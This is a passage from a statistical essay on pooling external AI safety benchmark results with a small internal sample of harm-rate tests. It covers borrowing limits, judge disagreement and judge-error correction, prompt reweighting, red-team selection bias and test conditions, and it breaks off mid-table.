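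Zhu and colleagues make similar criticisms of the method in small trials, and object that an all-or-nothing decision can't reflect the size of a mismatch. They mention a refinement, equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof, so the evaluator pools only if the data show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. That principle is sounder, but 100 internal prompts are too few to meet it. Even if both samples show a rate of 5%, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.8 to +3.8 points, so the evaluator couldn't show that the difference is below 2.3 points.

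Another option is to adjust the weight gradually. Oberst and colleagues replace the unknown δ² in the formula for w* with the square of the observed difference. Random error adds to the observed difference, so this tends to overstate δ² and give the external results less weight. In the running example, the method's typical error is 1.57 points when the rates match. It stays below the internal estimate's typical error until the rates differ by about 3.3 points, and it never rises much above 2.4 points.

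This method looks like a better choice than test-then-pool for an evaluator who fears a moderate mismatch. In simulations with normally distributed data, Oberst and colleagues found that it tolerated more bias than four published alternatives in every setting they tried. Most methods performed worst at intermediate biases, which were large enough to add error but too small to detect easily.

No method of this kind can improve on the internal estimate at every value of δ. Oberst and colleagues explain that the evaluator has to estimate δ by subtracting one estimate from the other, and the variance of that difference is at least as large as the variance of the internal estimate. Estimating the bias in the external results is therefore at least as hard as estimating the harm rate itself. When the observed rate is 5% in both samples, the observed difference is zero, so test-then-pool and the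 gradual method both pool completely, whatever the true difference.

### The most that external results can be worth

Suppose, generously, that the evaluator knows the size of δ but not its direction, and can use the ideal weight. (Knowing the direction as well would allow them simply to subtract δ.) The smallest possible error then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{MSE}=\frac{1}{v_{int}}+\frac{1}{v_{ext}+\delta^2}.$$

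Each internal prompt adds 1/[θ(1 − θ)] to the right-hand side. Dividing the external term by that amount gives the effective number of borrowed prompts:

$$N_{eff}=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{v_{ext}+\delta^2}\ \le\ \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{\delta^2}.$$

The limit on the right doesn't depend on the size of the external set. A larger set reduces v_ext but doesn't change δ.

| Rate difference (points) | Worth of 1,000 external results, ideal weight | Worth of an unlimited set, ideal weight | Worth of 1,000 results, simple pooling |
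|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 655 | 1,900 | 644 |
| 1 | 322 | 475 | 277 |
| 2 | 106 | 119 | 27 |
| 3 | 50 | 53 | −40 |
| 5 | 19 | 19 | −77 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | −94 |

When the external and internal rates differ by 10 percentage points, a million external results are about as informative as five internal prompts. When they differ by 3 points, a million external results are about as informative as 53 internal prompts, and the first thousand alone are as informative as 50. Simply pooling the results at a 3-point difference harms the estimate as much as discarding 40 of the evaluator's own 100 prompts.

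By these figures, the entire external set can replace at most 19 runs of the agent task described earlier if the evaluator expects a difference of about 5 points. At $30 and twenty minutes of review per run, that saves at most $570 and a little over six hours of review. Careful matching and weighting could easily take longer than the review.

### Repeated templates

The external sample may also be smaller than it looks. Prompt sets often consist of a few templates with details filled in automatically, such as the name of a chemical. If a template gets past the model's refusals once, its variants probably will too, so 1,000 such results contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

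Suppose every template has k variants, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template. The variance of the external rate is then

$$v_{ext}=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where m is the total number of results. Dividing m by the factor in brackets gives the equivalent number of independent results. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ is the variance of the success rates across templates, divided by θ(1 − θ). It is 0 if all templates work equally often and 1 if each template either always works or never does.

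A set of 50 templates with 20 variants each gives 1,000 results. If one template in ten works half the time and the others never work, the average rate is 5% and ρ is 0.47. The factor in brackets is then 10, so the 1,000 results give as much information as 100 independent ones. Even unlimited variants of the same 50 templates would raise that number only to about 106.

An evaluator who overlooks this will still give the external results 91% of the weight and report the narrow interval. That interval will then contain the true rate only about half the time, even if δ is zero. The evaluator can correct this by calculating the harmful share for each template and estimating the variance from the spread of those shares. The same problem and correction apply to prompts when a laboratory collects several responses to each one. Both corrections require the laboratory to disclose which results share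 a template or prompt.

### Why a cleverer rule does not remove the risk

When a decision has a strict limit on errors, in most common cases no rule for borrowing can improve it without a drawback. This has been proved, and it applies even to rules designed to borrow when the rates match and hold back when they don't.

The developer's limit is again 8%, and the evaluator clears a model only if a test at the 5% level rules out a rate of 8% or more. Clearing a model that should have failed is a type I error, and the chance of correctly clearing a safer model is the test's power. With the internal prompts alone, the evaluator clears a model if it gives at most three harmful responses in 100. A model with a true rate of 8% then passes 3.7% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% passes only 26% of the time.

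Suppose the evaluator now uses test-then-pool with the external results, 50 harmful in 1,000. If the internal count is zero, the model passes on the internal results alone. If the count is between one and nine, the two samples don't differ significantly, so the evaluator pools them, and the pooled total is low enough to rule out 8%. If the count is ten or more, it differs significantly from the external rate, so the evaluator uses only the internal results, and the model fails. The chance of passing rises to 97% for a model with a 5% rate, which is a large gain in power, but a model with an 8% rate now passes 72% of the time.

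The external results were fixed before the internal evaluation began, so the procedure amounts to clearing the model whenever the internal count is nine or fewer. The evaluator could have adopted that rule without any external data, with the same power and type I error. To bring the error back below 5%, they would have to return to a cutoff of three or fewer and lose the gain in power.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove this for every case where a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning one that has the highest power of all tests with the same error limit, whatever the true rate. Such a test exists for a single harm rate and a one-sided limit. Any borrowing rule with fixed external data is a test on the internal data, so it can't have more power than the uniformly most powerful test with the same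 error limit.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give the example of a trial in 40 children of a drug already tested in adults. The drug is of interest if more than 20% of patients respond, and without borrowing, 13 children must respond for it to count as effective. In the adult trial, 12 of 40 patients responded. Test-then-pool lowered the requirement for the children to 11, which raised the type I error from 4.3% to 16%. Several Bayesian methods lowered it to 11 or 12. When the researchers tightened each method's threshold to control the error, all the methods required 13 again. They also tried a deliberately extreme rule that borrowed only when the two response rates were identical. After the same correction, the drug counted as effective with 12 responders but not with 13.

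A later paper by the same three statisticians, *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023), shows how to check a claimed gain in power. They calculate the type I error of the method with borrowing, loosen the test without borrowing until its type I error is the same, and then compare the power of the two. In the 8% example, the gain in power is exactly zero.

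The proof has exceptions. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) deals with trials that test one drug in several diseases at once. In these trials, no single test is best against every possible pattern of effects, so sharing data can increase power for the patterns that matter most. An evaluator who runs new prompts in ten harm categories and shares information among them is in a similar position. But the paper warns that most borrowing methods aren't designed to control type I error, so even in this case an evaluator may do better with an ordinary correction for multiple tests.

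### Estimates can adapt, but intervals generally cannot

A different limit applies when an evaluator wants an estimate rather than a pass-or-fail decision. Chen and colleagues compare practical methods with an ideal "oracle" that is given an upper bound on the bias. The oracle pools the data if the bound is below one standard error of the trial's estimate, and otherwise uses the trial alone. In the worst case, no method can have an error of a smaller order of magnitude than the oracle's.

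Estimates can come close to the oracle even when the bound is unknown. One method shrinks the observed difference between the two sources towards zero by a set number of standard errors, stopping if it reaches zero. It treats what remains as bias, corrects the external estimate by that amount, and then pools.

Chen's team simulated trials of about 250 patients with 10,000 outside patients. When there was no hidden bias, the trial-only estimate had 29 times the oracle's mean squared error, and the adaptive estimate had 3.6 times. With a very large bias, the adaptive estimate had a little over twice the error of the trial-only estimate because the method always leaves part of the bias uncorrected, though the added error is bounded.

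They also applied it to ten trials of diabetes and heart drugs, each paired with insurance records. In one, CARMELINA, the trial estimate showed slightly more cardiovascular events on the drug, while the records showed fewer. The combined estimate was almost identical to the records' estimate. The trial's own estimate was too imprecise for anyone to judge whether the combined estimate was an improvement.

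Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no confidence interval can adapt to an unknown bias. An interval that keeps its coverage for every difference up to some bound must be about as long as the bound requires, even when the true difference is tiny. In the running example, with 100 internal prompts, data from a 2-point difference look much like data from no difference, so an interval that is reliable when the difference is 2 points can't be short when there is none. Unless the evaluator has strong prior grounds for believing that the difference is far below one internal standard error, an interval that holds in the worst case will be the internal interval or one of similar length.

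A bound on the difference between the two rates does help, but it has to come from another source because the two samples can't measure the difference precisely enough. The oracle's interval is the pooled interval widened by the bound on each side. If the evaluator can defend a bound of one point, the interval is ±2.3 points, compared with ±4.3 for the internal results alone. The advantage disappears when the bound reaches about 3 points.

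In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) also compare estimates with an oracle, which is calculated using the true bound. They choose the estimate whose worst-case error exceeds the oracle's by the smallest percentage, and recommend this sort of adaptation over a preliminary test. Their method doesn't remove the trade-off either, but it shows how much not knowing the bound adds to the worst-case error.

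### Gains on average

Defenders of borrowing can fairly reply that these limits concern the worst case, while an evaluator faces only one true difference, which may well be small. Kopp-Schneider's team don't want to discourage borrowing either. They suggest that the important question is whether the outside information deserves trust, since reliable information does reduce the chance of a wrong decision. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) describes earlier simulations in which consistent outside data both lowered the type I error and raised power, while inconsistent data caused losses.

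One way to formalise the reply is to average the type I error over possible control rates. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) describes such an average, which weights the error at each rate by how plausible that rate seemed at the planning stage. The average error can be acceptable even if the error at the least favourable rate is high.

Some trial teams openly accept a higher type I error in exchange for power. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on the TIGRIS trial of a sepsis treatment, explains that the analysis will make this trade by using results from an earlier trial, with a type I error above 5%. It concedes that this approach has no advantage for anyone whose main concern is that error. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) propose a more disciplined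 version, in which the extra error a trial may accept depends on the observed conflict between old and new data.

In a safety evaluation, a higher type I error rate means a greater chance of releasing a model that is less safe than the developer promised. The developer gains from a looser test while users bear most of the risk, so the developer shouldn't decide alone how much extra error is acceptable.

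Suppose the differences between comparable benchmarks and the internal rate are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ. The average squared difference is then τ², which replaces δ² in the formulas for mean squared error above. Pooling improves the estimate on average as long as τ is below 2.3 points. If τ is 1 point, pooling reduces the average mean squared error by 74%, although about one benchmark in 45 would still make the estimate worse.

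With the best weight for that τ, an interval of ±2.1 points has 95% coverage across all such benchmarks. It is half as long as the internal interval, but for a benchmark that is 3 points off, its coverage is only 39%.

*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) reports similar results for yes-or-no outcomes. The paper simulates small trials with four or eight historical control groups and a typical response rate of 20%. When true rates varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 percentage points, test-then-pool kept the type I error rate below its 2.5% limit and borrowing reduced the typical error of the estimated treatment effect. When the standard deviation was roughly 5 points, borrowing reduced the estimate's typical error only if the historical groups had 30 patients each rather than 90.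 These results assume that nobody chose the historical studies for their outcomes.

The argument from averages therefore depends on τ, and an evaluator can learn very little about τ from one internal sample paired with one benchmark. The evaluator needs a record of how much harm rates have differed across many comparable pairs, or separate measurements of what makes them differ, such as the judge and the prompts.

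## Screening for differences in judging

The judge is the easiest cause of a rate difference to check, because an evaluator who has the stored responses can score them again without running the model. It is also a sensible cause to check first, since changing only the judge moved harm rates in recent studies by much more than 2.3 percentage points, the difference at which pooling stops helping in the running example.

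### The same responses under five judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompts. They took five public benchmarks that all base their harm categories on AI providers' usage policies. Each benchmark has its own prompts and judge, and they paired every prompt set with every judge, for 25 combinations. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five judges scored the same answers, so differences between judges on one prompt set can't come from chance variation in the answers.

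The prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, gave these average rates:

| Judge taken from | What the judge counts as harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | 0.29 |
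| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.12 |

The choice of judge can reverse which set of prompts looks more dangerous. With each benchmark's own judge, the rate is 97% for ForbiddenQuestions and 20% for JailbreakBench. With JailbreakBench's judge for both, the rate for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts drops to 12%, below JailbreakBench's 20%.

Much of this range comes from different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. A judge whose rubric counts any answer as harmful is following the rubric correctly when it flags a harmless one. On the estimand form, these differences count as mismatched success criteria, and the evaluator has to rescore the responses or leave them out.

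For each model, the two researchers measured how much the harm rate varied when they changed either the judge or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped judges and 9.9 when they swapped prompts. Harm rates from JailbreakBench's judge varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. A judge that flags few responses has little room to vary, so this doesn't make it the most accurate.

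How much the judges disagreed also depended on the prompts. The standard deviation across judges was about 0.11 for prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which mostly ask for specific things, and 0.197 for prompts from HarmEval, whose creators selected them for toxic wording. Results from prompts with a clear test of success are therefore better to borrow.

Agreement also varied with the type of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.842 for fraud but only 0.290 for privacy, 0.372 for political campaigning and 0.387 for hate, harassment and violence. The low correlation for privacy is a good reason to distrust external privacy results. The high correlation for fraud isn't enough to accept external fraud results, because rank correlation compares only the order of the models,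 not their rates. If one benchmark always gave twice the rate of another, the correlation would be 1, but pooling their results would still be a mistake.

The prompts with the most disagreement were mostly borderline cases. One type asked how someone could use a data breach to obtain private information. Some judges penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only explanations that gave usable steps.

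The evidence that judges matter more than prompts is weaker than the two medians suggest. Swapping judges had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and the researchers call the result suggestive. They tested small open models, including three altered to stop them refusing, and the harm rates were high (57% on HarmEval with its own judge). For a model with a harm rate near 5%, the spread in percentage points could be much smaller.

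### The same definition in twelve wordings

Agreeing on a definition of harm doesn't remove differences in judging. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the definition and the judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) fixed and wrote twelve versions of the judge's instructions. Half told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of the twelve also described the judge as an expert. Six models had each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, so again only the judging varied.

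DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording alone, with the same structure and description of the judge, accounted for up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, from 3.2% to 5.2%.

Even a low rate can change with the wording of the judging instructions. MiniMax M2 had a rate of 0% under one wording and 4.2% under another. Compared with an overall verdict, claim-by-claim judging lowered DeepSeek's average rate from about 30% to 23% but raised MiniMax's from 0.4% to 2.8%, so no fixed adjustment could convert rates from one type of instruction to the other for both models.

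Requests about copyright caused most of the disagreement. Their rate changed by 39.6 points between wordings, while no other category changed by more than 5.4, and the rate for harassment was zero under every wording. An evaluator whose definition of harm excludes copyright can drop those prompts and avoid much of the disagreement. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

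Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, changed the judge model instead and gave both judges the same instructions. They collected more than 7 million responses from 21 open models. The correlation between the two judges' results was 0.990 for how often the models refused harmless requests, but only 0.356 for compliance with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

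An author then read 50 disagreements and agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. Since these counts add up to 88, the author must have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases. Those can't have been disagreements about whether a response was harmful, so the check gives little reason to prefer either judge.

### How judging errors change a rate

Even a tenfold gap between judges can come from a small difference in their errors. To see why, take a careful human verdict as the truth, so that θ is the share of responses that are really harmful. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a safe one. A flagged response is either a harmful one that the judge caught or a safe one that it got wrong. The observed rate r is the sum of the two:

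$$r = TPR\cdot\theta + FPR\cdot(1-\theta).$$

With θ = 5%, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.05, the observed rate is 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%. Although this judge looks fairly accurate, the observed rate is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the responses it flags are safe. If the same judge had flagged 50 of the external laboratory's 1,000 responses, the best estimate of the true rate would be zero, because it would also flag about 50 of 1,000 responses if none were harmful.

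At low harm rates, false positives affect the measured rate far more than missed harms do, because almost all responses are safe. If θ is 5%, two judges whose false-positive rates differ by 2.4 points will give rates 2.3 points apart. Their true-positive rates would need to differ by 46 points to have the same effect. In Al Hasan and Biswas's example, one judge flagging one more safe response in every hundred would be enough to explain the gap.

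Some designers instead prioritise missing few harmful responses. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tuned their group of judges this way in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an industry consortium's test of eight open models, and they note that this tends to raise false positives. That is reasonable for a filter, but it makes the results less suitable for borrowing.

Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false positive. If a judge's mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of 5% would make about 40% of completely safe prompts look harmful at least once in ten attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) found that attacks which sample many responses owe a disproportionate share of their apparent success to these false positives.

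### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{r-FPR}{TPR-FPR}.$$

In the example, (9.25% − 5%)/0.85 = 5%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and derive its variance. Write J for TPR − FPR, n for the number of responses that the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and safe responses in a separate human-labelled sample. Then

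$$Var(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{TPR(1-TPR)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{FPR(1-FPR)}{m_0}\right].$$

The first term is the random error in the observed rate, and the other two come from estimating the judge's error rates. Dividing by J² increases all three.

With 1,000 external responses and a true rate of 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points if the judge is perfect. With the judge in the example, the standard error rises to 1.08 points even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the evaluator estimates those error rates from 200 labelled responses, 10 harmful and 190 safe, the standard error is 2.14 points, about the same as from the 100 internal prompts alone.

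The equation also converts a limit on harmful responses into a limit on flagged responses. With the example's judge, a limit of 8% harmful becomes a limit of 11.8% flagged. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the equation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold when the judge is imperfect. Their test makes the threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In their experiments, every practical method had clearly less power than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates.

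If people have to label responses anyway, the judge may not be needed. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human preferences between chatbot answers, and none gave a corrected rate with lower variance than the rate from human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge did. In the example here, the FPR would have to be below about 3.4% for the corrected rate to have the lower variance, even if the judge could score unlimited responses.

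Other ways of using the labels work better. The table assumes 1,000 external responses with a 5% harm rate, the same judge as before, and 200 human labels on responses from that set. The last column shows the number of perfectly judged responses that would give the same standard error.

| Use of the 200 labels | Standard error (points) | Equivalent responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates and apply the correction | 1.80 | 147 |
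| Ignore the judge and use the harmful share of the labelled sample | 1.54 | 200 |
| Start from that share and adjust it using the judge's verdicts | 1.26 | 297 |
| Label every flagged response and a random sample of the rest | 0.92 | 563 |

The first three rows use random samples. The third, a version of prediction-powered inference, compares the judge's rate in the whole set with its rate in the labelled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference to the human estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this approach the most reliable of those compared, because it falls back on the human labels when the judge is poor.

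The design in the last row concentrates human labels where the uncertainty is. The judge flags about 92 responses, and people check all of those plus a random 108 of the remaining 908. To estimate the total number of harmful responses, the evaluator multiplies the harmful share of the random sample by 908 and adds the number found among the flagged responses. The design's weakness is that the random sample will often contain no harmful responses. Even then, the judge could have missed harm in up to 2.7% of the unflagged group (a one-sided 95% limit), which could add 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The evaluator therefore needs an exact interval for that part of the estimate.

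Labelling can also take as much time as reviewing new data. At twenty minutes per agent log, 200 labels take 67 hours. In the same time, reviewers could check 200 new internal runs, which would cost $6,000 in computing but require no assumption about the external prompts or model. Even with the best design and the ideal weight, the external set is worth more than 200 new runs only if the remaining rate difference is below about 1.2 points.

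### Why error rates do not carry over

It would be much cheaper to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures. Lee and colleagues show that this works when the true harm rate changes, provided that the judge treats harmful and safe responses as it did before. But if the true-positive and false-positive rates on the new set differ from the assumed ones by ΔTPR and ΔFPR, the corrected rate is off by

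$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta TPR+(1-\theta)\,\Delta FPR}{J}.$$

Suppose the true harm rate is 5% and the evaluator assumes a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. If the FPR on the external set is actually 2%, the corrected harm rate is 1.6%. If the FPR is actually 8%, the corrected harm rate is 8.4%, and the model appears to exceed the 8% limit.

Differences of this size do occur. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked one automated judging system against 600 human labels. The system wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attacks in chemistry but under 3% in every other field, and it missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled collections. The most accurate judge had a false positive rate of 5.8% on one collection and 3.9% on the other.

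Fiedler explains that a poor judge makes the problem worse because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. In one experiment, a judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.382 for one model and only 0.094 for the other, where a mismatch would grow more than tenfold. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but a correction with shared error rates estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. The experiment used questions with known answers, not safety tests, so the size of the error may not carry over, but dividing by a small J would still magnify any mismatch.

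The MLCommons benchmark shows the same problem in safety data. On 859 human-labelled responses, its judges missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, they would flag 37.9% of responses even if none were harmful. But the benchmark reported rates of only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreak attacks. Correcting for the judges' errors gives harm rates of −59% and −42%, which are impossible, so those error rates can't be the same in the benchmark's main data.

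The labelled responses came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models, while the main test used 264 requests and eight models. A plausible explanation is that the labelled set contained more of the strange, half-compliant answers that are hard to judge. Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may vary with the attack, type of harm and model, and that readers shouldn't treat the absolute rates as precise.

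Replacing negative estimates with zero, a common convention, would hide this warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when applying the same correction to an automated classifier. The replacement is harmless when the observed rate is slightly below the FPR by chance. With the MLCommons figures, however, it would give an estimated harm rate of exactly zero both with and without attacks. An evaluator who gets a clearly negative estimate should discard the error rates and label some of the actual responses.

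Precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, carries over even less well because it depends on the harm rate as well as the judge. With the example's judge, it is 49% when θ is 5% and 82% when θ is 20%. Schwinn and colleagues multiply reported success rates by precision, which removes false positives. But their labellers saw only responses that a judge had flagged, so the labels don't measure how many harmful responses that judge missed. This selection also removed most of the easy refusals, which may partly explain why judges in their tests did little better than chance.

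### Rescoring an external set

The evaluator should first ask the laboratory for its stored prompts, responses and original verdicts. A laboratory that has published only a total may still have them. If it can't release harmful material, it may be willing to run the internal judge itself. MLCommons, for example, keeps its attack prompts private but retains the evidence for controlled review by auditors and trusted researchers.

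Before anyone sees a new external rate, the evaluator should fix the internal judge's model version, instructions, threshold and randomness settings. Zhang's results show how much freedom the evaluator would otherwise have to choose a convenient wording for the instructions. The judge then scores all the internal and external responses with these settings.

Comparing the new verdicts with the original ones shows how much the change of judge matters. Suppose the original judge flagged 50 of the 1,000 external responses and the internal judge flags 93, including 40 of the original 50. The rate rises by 4.3 points, entirely because of the judging, since the responses are identical. Only the 63 responses on which the judges disagree add random error, so the standard error of the change is 0.8 points. The original 5% had matched the internal rate partly because the laboratory used a more lenient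 judge.

Rescoring puts both sets under the same rules, but the internal judge may still make more mistakes on one set than on the other. People should therefore check a sample of responses from each external set, with a separate sample for each model if the set covers several. They should check all 100 internal responses, since there are so few. The labellers shouldn't know a response's source or the judge's verdict, and at least two of them should label some of the same responses. Maple's team had nine reviewers label 40 responses, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88, but a single person labelled most of the rest.

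The evaluator can then estimate the external harm rate from the labels and verdicts, preferably with the design in the last row of the table. The estimate's interval has to include the uncertainty from the labelling. An evaluator who uses the formula can do this by recalculating the estimate thousands of times, redrawing the responses and the judge's error rates each time, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. If the external prompts come from templates, the evaluator should redraw whole templates.

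If the laboratory has kept only totals but its judge is public, the evaluator can run that judge on the 100 internal responses. Both rates then come from the same judge, which helps the evaluator spot a large mismatch. This doesn't convert the external total to the internal definition of harm, and the public judge may make different mistakes on the two sets of responses.

If a set reports only the total number of flagged responses and the judge is unknown, the evaluator should exclude it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses were flagged. If the judge caught 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged between 0% and 5% of safe ones, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5.6%. If it caught only half of the harmful responses and never flagged a safe one, the true rate would be 10%. More responses wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the judge.

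## Screening for differences in prompts, test conditions and models

Even after one judge has scored both sets of responses and people have checked its verdicts, the two harm rates can differ because of the prompts, the test conditions or the model. Evaluators can often correct for differences in prompts without new runs, since a large external set usually contains several kinds of prompt and they can weight each kind separately. Reweighting can't correct for differences in test conditions or model versions, because these tend to be the same throughout a set.

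### Correcting the mix of prompts

When Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the judge fixed and swapped the prompts, harm rates typically varied by about 10 points. Part of such a difference may be just a different mix of harm categories, which is easy to repair. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 external responses are harmful after rescoring, and that the set covers two categories:

| Category | External prompts | Harmful responses | External rate | Share of the target distribution |
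|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 12 | 2% | 30% |
| Cybercrime | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 70% |

The evaluator multiplies each category's external rate, r_k, by the category's share of the target distribution, π_k, and adds the results:

$$\hat\theta=\sum_k \pi_k r_k=0.3\times2\%+0.7\times9.5\%=7.25\%.$$

This estimate is right if the two sources have the same rate within each category. The correction raises the standard error from 0.69 to 1.04 points, because 70% of the estimate now depends on 400 prompts.

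Now suppose the cybercrime prompts also differ between the external evaluation and the target distribution. Half of the external ones are blunt requests, which succeed 2% of the time, and half are presented as security research, which succeed 17% of the time. In the target distribution, 80% of cybercrime prompts are presented as research, so the rate for the category is 14% and the overall harm rate is 10.4%. Reweighting by category alone still gives 7.25%, which would wrongly put the model under the developer's 8% limit. An evaluator who had recorded whether each prompt was presented as research could reweight by that as well and recover the 10.4% rate.

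The internal results are unlikely to reveal the problem. They include about 70 cybercrime prompts, so the 4.5-point difference in that category is only about one standard error, and a significance test would miss it more than 80% of the time. Reading fifty prompts from each set is a better way to find the problem.

Finer categories hide fewer differences of this kind, but each contains fewer prompts. *SORRY-Bench*, the benchmark used in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), has 44 harm categories in four broad domains. A hundred internal prompts would give about two per category, which is too few to check anything. They would give 25 per domain, but the domains are so broad that a single one covers every kind of crime.

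Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the external set. If a fifth of the target distribution is in Spanish and all the external prompts are in English, the evaluator can borrow external results for the English part but has to rely on internal results for the rest.

Even prompts with the same topic and language can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports tests of seven models on more than 170,000 variants of HarmBench's 200 requests, in 60 languages, with each variant made by putting a request into a template. Three of the models complied with at least one variant of every request they had refused in its original wording. Paraphrasing the template lowered the requests' overall success rate for six of the seven models, but paraphrasing had raised success rates on another benchmark, WildGuard. A correction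 for wording that works on one benchmark may therefore shift the estimate in the wrong direction on another.

Running both prompt sets on a cheap reference model is a practical way to compare their difficulty. If the model responds harmfully to 4% of the external cybercrime prompts and 12% of the internal ones, the internal prompts are probably harder for the target model too, though a prompt that elicits a harmful response from one model may be easy for another to refuse. Item response models make this comparison more formally by estimating each prompt's difficulty from many models' results.

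### Red-team sets that keep only the successes

Some published sets contain only the attacks that worked. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of reasoning traces from open-weight models, includes only the 2,017 traces that were already labelled harmful or partially harmful. This suits its purpose of studying how harm develops from one sentence of reasoning to the next. But the harmful share is 100% by construction, so the set can't be used to estimate how often models reason harmfully.

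Rerunning the successful attacks doesn't remove the bias, even on the same model under the same conditions. If the chance of success p varies between prompts and has an average of θ, the attacks that succeeded once will succeed again at a rate of

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}=\theta+\frac{Var(p)}{\theta}.$$

If one prompt in ten works half the time and the rest never work, the harm rate across all prompts is 5%. The prompts that worked once will work again 50% of the time, so a set selected to contain only those prompts overstates the harm rate tenfold.

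An evaluator can't calculate a rate from red-team results without a record of the failed attacks, because the rate depends on how many attacks the testers tried. Even with a complete log, the attempts are not independent if the testers adapted each one to the model's last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that counting such attempts as independent trials inflates the sample size by a factor equal to the number of attempts in each campaign. Fifty campaigns of 20 attempts each are closer to 50 independent results than to 1,000.

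### Test conditions

In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted answers and to its limit on response length. David Gringras, a doctor at Harvard, describes this case in a forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and gives it as his reason for studying test conditions.

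In that study, Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put six leading models through four benchmarks. These covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model reasons and uses simple tools in a loop;
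- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer;
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference (points) |
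|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

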